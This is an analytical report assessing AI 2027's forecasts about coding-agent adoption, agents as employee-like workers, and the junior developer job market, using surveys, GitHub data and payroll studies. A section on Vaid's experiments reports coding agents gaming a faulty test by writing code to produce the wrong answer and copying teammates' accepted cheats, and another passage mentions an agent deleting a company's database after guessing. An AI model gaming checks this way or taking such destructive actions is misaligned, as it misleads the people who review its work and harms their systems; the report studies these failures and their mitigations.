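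About 22% of developers got more than 80% of their code from agents, and about one in five wrote nothing without AI. JetBrains then sorted respondents with a cluster analysis, a procedure that puts people with similar answers together, and settled on three groups:

| Group | Share of developers | Code from agents | With AI assistance | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
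| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

Manual coders are 23% of developers, and only 10% of developers don't use agents every week, so at least 13% must be manual coders who use agents weekly. These developers use agents regularly, but only for a minor part of their job. Even among heavy users of Claude Code and Codex, only about half are agentic coders.

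In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers got over 80% of their code from agents, compared with around 16% in Europe and the UK. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript got an average of 54% to 55% of their code from agents, while those who use C and C++ still wrote 38% of theirs by hand. About a quarter of senior developers got over 80% of their code from agents, a larger share than among juniors.

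These figures don't measure the share of the world's new code that agents write. JetBrains gives every developer equal weight, however much code they produce. If one developer's agents write 1,000 lines and another developer writes 100 by hand, the average of their two shares is 50%, but agents wrote 91% of the lines. The figures are also self-reported, and developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

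### Lower figures from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known independent survey. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 24,752 professional developers answered a question about using AI agents at work. Of these, 14.9% used agents daily, 9.2% weekly and 7.7% less often. Another 36.7% had no plans to use them. This survey is the best baseline for mid-2025, because JetBrains' figures for that period cover individual tools.

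In late April 2026 Stack Overflow put the question to a smaller sample of 1,100 people. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the answers with those of all respondents a year earlier:

| Use of AI agents at work | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less | 8% | 9% |
| Any use | 31% | 59% |

Half of the respondents used agents at least weekly in April, while JetBrains reported 90% in the following months. A month or two of growth can't explain a 40-point gap. Including other professions in the sample doesn't explain it either, since the figure for full-stack developers was 51%.

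Stack Overflow's definition probably explains part of the difference. In 2025 it described agents as software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". A developer who approves each of Claude Code's commands could reasonably tell Stack Overflow that they don't use agents and tell JetBrains that they do. The two companies also reach different people. Of Stack Overflow's April respondents, 21% used no AI at all at work, and people who still look up answers on a website may be slower to hand work to agents. JetBrains has the larger and better-weighted sample, so its total is more trustworthy, but the true share in mid-2026 could well be 10 or 20 points below 90%. Both companies found that use is rising. Weekly use in Stack Overflow's surveys more than doubled in a year, and most of the growth was in daily use.

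Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in full in October, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots, and that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. The 73% has a different base from the other two figures because it excludes everyone who uses neither an assistant nor an agent. If the 66% and the 73% refer to the same tools, about 48% of AI users work with them every day, and the share of all developers is lower.

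Fewer than half of the respondents answered the questions about AI. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust, only 74 chose the option for people who were unsure or didn't use AI tools. Most non-users evidently skipped the question or never saw it, so any percentage from this part of the survey probably overstates developers' enthusiasm for AI.

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys are also hard to compare because of changes that Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists. The general question was about AI tools in the respondent's development process in 2025, and about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work in 2026. Stack Overflow also stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession, so analysts now have to use those who create code as a primary part of their job. In both years respondents were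 volunteers, who mostly saw the survey on Stack Overflow's own site, blog or mailing list.

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools of any kind in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Most developers had therefore already adopted AI when AI 2027 came out, and the kind of tool they used changed over the following year.

### A survey of web developers, and one of agent users

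*The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that web developers in the State of Web Dev AI survey attributed about 28% of their code to AI in 2025 and 56% in 2026, when the survey had 7,258 respondents. The 2026 figure is close to the 54% to 55% that JetBrains found for JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of the web. The match is partly luck, because the web survey includes any AI-generated code, while JetBrains includes only code that came entirely from agents. The web survey's organisers, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, warn that developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to respond. That bias was presumably present in 2025 too, so it casts less doubt on the doubling than on the percentages themselves.

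Some surveys can't measure uptake because they include only people who already use agents. Temporal, which sells software for running long automated jobs, commissioned a survey of agent users in the US and UK and kept 554 responses. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) reports that 80.8% used agents daily, up from 47.3% a year before, and advertises this as a 71% leap in agent use. The 80.8% is therefore the share of agent users who use them daily. The leap is also a doubtful measure of growth, because the survey excluded anyone who tried agents and gave them up during the year.

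### Signatures in public code

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% had adopted them. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), gives 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025. Either range is high for tools that had mostly been on sale for less than a year.

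This measure counts projects, so it can overstate or understate how many developers use agents. A project with 50 contributors counts as an adopter if one of them once tried Claude Code. Robbes and colleagues found some projects with only a handful of agent commits and others where agents had co-authored the majority. A team whose members have all switched off the signature counts as not using agents at all.

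By June 2026 a follow-up on newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample, with a large proportion of projects built almost entirely by agents. It also reported that its methods had probably missed a good deal of agent activity. But agents should be most common in new projects, because their code doesn't have to fit into an old codebase and because a hobbyist with an agent can start many projects. The study is therefore weak evidence about the daily work of professionals who maintain older software.

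Counting commits favours heavy users even more. Imagine 100 developers, of whom five use agents and make 20 commits a day each, while the other 95 make two each. The agents sign 100 of the 290 commits, or 34%, although only 5% of the developers use them. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code was authoring 4% of public commits on GitHub, and forecast a share of over 20% by the end of the year (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*). In January, 18% of JetBrains' respondents had used Claude Code at work. Both figures can be right, since most of those people were presumably still making many commits without it, or without its signature.

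Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* tracks these signatures daily and treats every count as a minimum. Its coverage is good for agents that open pull requests from the cloud, but for some agents it misses work done on a developer's own machine. On 2 November 2026, 21% of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests carried an agent's signature, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). On 1 December, the share was 17.8% of 1,990 (Amplifying, 2026). The latest 2,000 pull requests on a site as busy as GitHub cover a very short time, so the share depends on which countries are at work and which automatic jobs are running. The drop is therefore not evidence that developers were abandoning agents.

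The index is especially unreliable for comparing tools because Amplifying counts Codex in pull requests and most other agents in commits, and one pull request can contain dozens of commits. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the output Amplifying could attribute to an agent, whereas JetBrains found about two and a half Claude Code users for every Codex user.

All of these shares are far below 90%, as expected, because a developer can use an agent every week and still open most pull requests without its signature, and most professional code is private. Greptile's 27.6% for April 2026 probably reflects professional work better than any figure from public GitHub, but it is also a minimum.

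### Revenue and user numbers

Claude Code's revenue grew at least as fast as its use. It was over $500 million a year in September 2025, and an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2026) put it at over $2.5 billion by 12 February 2026. That seems to be the latest figure for Claude Code alone. Anthropic said the rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it must have been somewhat over $1 billion in early January, at least twice the September level. JetBrains' figures put the growth in users between September and January at 1.5 times. Revenue per user evidently rose, as one would expect when developers run agents for longer and pay by the token, so revenue growth overstates the growth in users.

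Later figures are for the whole company, and neither separates out revenue from Claude Code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion. The prospectus for its share sale shows a much smaller sum, $16.3 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The annualised figure projects a recent rate over a full year, while the prospectus figure is revenue the company had already earned.

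Anthropic has also said that Claude Code's weekly users doubled between 1 January and 12 February 2026. It did not give the number of users, as Amplifying notes, so the doubling could be from 500,000 to one million or from two million to four million. The period began just after the last week of December, when few people write code for work, so part of the increase was probably developers returning from their holidays.

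### Whether many companies found a use

A survey of developers doesn't directly measure adoption by companies, because a developer may use an agent that the employer doesn't know about. But AI 2027's claim requires only that companies in a range of industries use agents in ordinary work.

Some professional developers outside AI companies were probably already using agents in mid-2025. In Stack Overflow's survey, 31.8% of professional developers, or nearly 7,900 people, said they used agents at work, and it is very unlikely that they all worked at AI companies. However, some of them defined "agent" loosely. When Stack Overflow asked people who used or built agents which ready-made ones they had used, 82% chose ChatGPT and 41% Claude Code. By JetBrains' count, only 3% of developers were using Claude Code at work at the time.

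By the end of the year, between 12% and 18% of professional developers were using Claude Code, just one of the available coding agents, and Anthropic was earning more than a billion dollars a year from it. These figures are for a specific product, so unlike the earlier evidence, they don't depend on what people meant by "agent."

In Stack Overflow's April 2026 sample, daily use was 55% in financial technology, 44% in software development, 38% in manufacturing, 36% in healthcare and 35% in government. It was lowest in energy, at 17%. The sample divided 1,100 people among 13 or more industries, so each figure could easily be off by 10 points, but even the energy figure suggests that use had spread beyond AI companies and start-ups. By the end of September 2026, over 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's products within a year, according to figures from its prospectus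 that Amplifying cites. Those figures cover all Claude products, so some of the customers may not use the coding agent.

The mark for the claim as AI 2027 worded it is "true on time". A stricter judge might want most professional developers to be using agents every week, and on that reading the mark is "true late":

| Date | Main evidence | Many companies use agents | Most developers use them weekly |
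|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 24% of professional developers use agents weekly; 3% use Claude Code | Probably | No |
| End of 2025 | 12% to 18% use Claude Code; 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of agents in October | Yes | Doubtful |
| Mid-2026 | 90% use agents weekly in JetBrains' survey, and 50% in Stack Overflow's April sample | Yes | Yes, or very nearly |

Both marks measure only use, not time saved or autonomy. In Stack Overflow's April sample, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

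## Comparing the agents of 2026 with employees who need managing

By mid-2026 most professional developers used coding agents every week, but frequent use is not the same as managing an agent like a colleague. AI 2027 compared agents with employees in its passage on 2025 and developed the comparison in two later chapters.

In the chapter on early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a model that has more factual knowledge than any person and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. But people can usually break a day's work into smaller pieces, so a reader could think of the model as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

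In AI 2027's chapter on late 2026, the market for junior software engineers "is in turmoil" because AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches. People who know how to manage and check teams of AIs "are making a killing", and business gurus tell applicants that knowing how to use AI is the most important skill to put on a résumé.

Researchers can use product documentation and experiments to test the comparison between coding agents and employees. To test the claims about jobs, they need payroll records and job adverts, which show who is getting work but not why.

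### What a manager expects of an employee

"Employee-like" is too vague to mark as a whole, but it has at least six parts that someone can check.

Coding agents can start from a loosely stated goal, as an employee can, but developers still do much of the work of making the goal precise. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag, one worker complains in Slack that the checkout page has felt slow all morning, and another asks Claude to investigate by comparing response times with that morning's release. Claude makes the comparison, reproduces the slow database query and starts on a fix, but the second worker had already supplied a good part of the diagnosis by telling it what to compare. For complex tasks, xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* recommends a plan mode, in which the developer can approve the agent's plan, comment on single steps or rewrite it before any work begins.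 In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions.

Agents are inconsistent about asking when they are unsure. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but the Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed when it should have asked. Their behavior also depends heavily on the model. Vaid gave agents coding problems with a faulty test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Even after seeing a teammate cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 runs, while most agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated.

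Agents can now retain some information across weeks. Claude Tag remembers instructions for each channel, but when a conversation goes idle, the system discards that conversation's working environment, including any code or files in it. An employee who has spent two weeks on the billing system remembers which parts break easily without having written it down, while the agent has that information only if it is in the code, the channel or its notes.

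Agents can also start work without a new request. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude checking a dashboard on a schedule, investigating alerts as they arrive, and sending reminders until somebody approves a document. Ramp's automations start more agent sessions than its staff do. But people set up these routines in advance, so they are weak evidence that agents have the initiative of a good employee, who also notices problems that nobody asked them to look for.

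The best illustration of an agent working with others is a demonstration by Jeff Wang, Cognition's president of new enterprise, which Nuñez describes. Somebody reports a broken feature in Slack, and Devin investigates, opens a pull request and tags the engineer responsible for that code. When a designer posts a file in the channel halfway through, Devin incorporates it. Cognition sells Devin and chose this example, so it shows that Devin can work this way but not how often it does.

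The comparison is weakest on the last part, answering for the result. Devin can test its change in a browser and post screenshots and a recording for a reviewer to check. But if the change loses customers' data, the company has to apologise and pay for the damage. The agent has no salary or reputation at stake, so responsibility falls on whoever gave it access and whoever approved its work.

### Running several agents at once

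A developer who manages one agent can wait for it to finish. Wang described engineers who give Devin a task, move on and start another, until each has "dozens of agents" running. The usual way to keep this under control has five steps:

1. Split the work. The developer looks for tasks that don't depend on each other, such as the dates on the billing page and a slow search box. Two agents that edit the same function will produce changes that conflict.
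2. Give each agent its own copy of the code. A cloud agent gets one on its remote machine. For local agents, developers can create a separate folder and branch for each, so that one agent's half-finished edits don't break another's tests.
3. Keep track of the sessions. Grok Build's new Agents Window, which Faisal reports is in open beta, puts them in one place.
4. Check the results automatically. The project's tests run first, and a second agent may then review the code and send it back with comments.
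5. Have a person approve each pull request before it is merged into the main code.

The agents can carry out most of this in parallel, but the developer has to give instructions and review results one at a time. That limits how many agents one person can supervise:

N = T / (i + r)

Here N is the number of agents, T is the time an agent takes to produce a result, i is the time to write its instructions, and r is the time to review the result. If an agent works for two hours, instructions take 10 minutes and review takes 20, a developer can keep four agents busy but has no time for anything else. With 24 agents, the developer would have five minutes per task for instructions and review together. Longer tasks raise T, but they usually produce larger changes, which take longer to review.

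The arithmetic fits the review bottlenecks at Anthropic and, by Smith's account, at Grok Build. Daws (2026) reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that agents are now among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that developers still decide what reaches production by checking it manually. Most of this evidence is testimony, some of it from companies that sell automated review. Public GitHub projects are a counterexample, because review can't be a bottleneck for teams that don't do it, and Russo found that more than half of the agents' merged pull requests there were merged within six minutes.

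In August 2026, Wang said that a person still approves every merge, but suspected that within about a year changes might "go through automatically". Cognition would benefit from this, since it sells both the agent and an automated reviewer. The forecast is plausible for the routine jobs Wang expects agents to take over, such as fixing bugs and security holes. Dropping the approval would change little in projects that approve changes almost unread. At Stripe, where people review every pull request from its minions, it would remove a real safeguard and leave only the tests and the reviewing agent to catch mistakes.

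### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's experiments, published in November 2026, show how a team of agents can defeat those checks. The 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, used programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

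Each agent worked in a private copy of the task. In the team experiments, it could also open a shared record of its teammates' code, with labels showing what the automatic check had accepted or rejected. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In live teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

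The difference between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this by varying how many accepted cheats the record contained. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was high partly because one sentence told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate comparison that changed only that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated with it and 4 of 68 without it.

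The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows come from several experiments with different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and no warning | 76% |
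| An unlabelled cheat and one warning from an honest agent | 15% |
| An unlabelled cheat and two warnings | 3% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could see a way to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 copied the approach.

A developer who checks a team of agents therefore has to control what the agents see as well as what gets merged. A merged pull request is much like an "accepted" label, since other agents will read that code later and may treat it as an approved example. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents can't write code to fit. Warnings should also come early and in the team's chat. A chat warning cut the cheating rate to 20% after an unlabelled cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated after the same warning if the system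 had already accepted the cheat. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

Less cheating seems to carry over when a new session starts. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Poor memory makes agents worse employees, but it may also stop them from passing on bad habits.

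Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Over four rounds on the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

No honest program could pass the tests in these experiments, whereas most real tests can be passed honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, but it was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A team would have to test the particular model it uses, under conditions where that model can see other agents' work.

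### What happened to junior developers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and measured the change in employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

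Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Separations had not risen, so the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people.

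Software shows a similar pattern. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in young developers' employment, even though American software job listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports an Associated Press estimate of about 7.1% unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates. The blog post *A proposal* (2026) reports that juniors' share of the engineers Anthropic hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since 2025. Anthropic is an unusual company, but it is among the heaviest users of coding agents.

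*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compared adverts for junior jobs, which required up to three years' experience, with adverts for senior jobs, which required four or more. In the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, junior software vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. Mechanical engineering, which is much less exposed to AI, had no such fall. Employers also asked for more experience for the same job titles.

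This evidence fits AI 2027's description of the market, but much of the decline came too early to fit its explanation. Junior vacancies began falling when AI could suggest short pieces of code but no company was selling a coding agent. According to ADP Research, the United States already had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. By July 2025, three months after AI 2027 came out, the gap for young workers in exposed occupations was 15%. Agents of the kind AI 2027 described could have caused little of that gap, so they could explain at most some of its widening to 19% over the following year.

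### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Interest rates rose from March 2022, a few months before the decline began. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to fund projects that will pay off years later, and software firms have many of those. *The class of 2026 is struggling to find jobs*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student publication, blames financial causes that began with the rate cuts of 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The estimated fall for the most exposed young workers, compared with the least exposed, stayed at about 18%, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

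Earlier over-hiring explains more of the decline. Software postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, after companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which over-hiring alone wouldn't explain.

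Other changes made the search for a first job harder:

- Many students had chosen computer science during the boom. A larger number of graduates can raise unemployment, but it doesn't explain why fewer young developers have jobs.
- Applicants began to automate their applications. Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026) cites a 239% rise in applications since ChatGPT, with software engineers the heaviest users of the automation. An employer that can't tell good beginners from bad ones may prefer to hire someone with a record.
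- An American tax change in 2022 stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately, which made new projects more expensive in the short run.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the same gap when they excluded computer occupations, and an only slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms. These results are good evidence that more than a technology slump affected young workers in general, but much weaker evidence about software, because they leave out the jobs in which over-hiring and the tax change mattered most.

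There are other reasons for caution. Adjusting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees reduces the estimated fall from 18% to 9%, although AI may be reducing the value of what degrees teach. A national survey found a much smaller gap than the payroll data for 2022 to 2024, though the two agreed closely on professional, information and financial services. An earlier analysis by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest controls, so other causes probably contributed to the earlier falls. The Stanford Review also cites a 2025 paper that found a similar decline in early-career employment but no sign that it came from firms adopting AI.

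The pattern of job losses makes AI's role more plausible. The losses were concentrated among young workers in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. Brynjolfsson, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), calls AI "part of the story". That seems right for junior developers, but nobody has reliably measured how large a part.

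### Is an agent really like an employee?

Comparing agents with employees is useful to developers in practice because an agent, like a new colleague, does better with a clear brief, a task of manageable size and someone who looks at its work early. The skill of the person in charge also seems to matter, judging by how widely METR's staff differed in the estimated time they saved with Claude Code. Kokotajlo and colleagues claimed only that the agents of 2025 would be "more like employees" than the AIs of 2024, and they stressed that their fictional agent's skills differed from a person's.

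A manager who takes the comparison too literally will trust agents for the wrong reasons. An employee who has done careful work for a year has earned some freedom, but an agent's good record in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Vaid's agents seldom cheated alone but nearly always did after one bad example. Twelve copies of one model may also share a blind spot, whereas twelve employees are likely to make different mistakes and catch one another's. An agent that reviews the copies' work may have the same blind spot if it runs on the same model.

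Most agents of late 2026 are less like an employee than like a contractor who arrives each morning with somebody else's handover notes. The contractor is quick and widely read, and can do a well-described job without help, but doesn't know why the team built the system as it did. Even this comparison is generous, because an agent can't be held to a contract. Thinking of an agent as an employee helps in deciding how to hand over work, but is a poor guide to how far to trust the result.

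### The marks for early and late 2026

Here, "true on time" means true by the end of April 2026 for the early-2026 passage and by early December 2026 for the late-2026 passage.

AI 2027's comparison of coding agents to a scatterbrained employee was "true on time". In the spring of 2026, agents were quick and capable on well-specified work, but they depended on people to plan and check it. Inside OpenAI in March, they seldom finished a 4-to-8-hour task without help. The comparison understated how well agents could do long tasks with a complete specification, such as the rebuild of gotree. Such tasks were rare enough that the description still fits the agents most developers had.

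The late-2026 passage is "partly true". The job market for junior developers was in serious trouble, and demand had shifted towards experienced ones. But the trouble was already well under way when AI 2027 came out, and the scenario's claim that AI caused it remains unproven. There is also no good evidence that people who manage AIs were earning very large sums. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay had changed far less than employment, though their data cover only base salaries and would miss large bonuses or share grants. No published pay data separate developers who manage agents from other senior developers.

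The gurus' advice about résumés has held up better than the research on the first year after ChatGPT would suggest. Westby and colleagues found that the remaining junior adverts asked for problem solving, communication and attention to detail instead of specialised AI skills. By September 2026, Hollingsworth and Forster were describing smaller businesses that hired graduates to help work out what to do with AI. One graduate had little success with hundreds of applications, then got a job at a civil engineering firm after showing an employee a group project that used AI.
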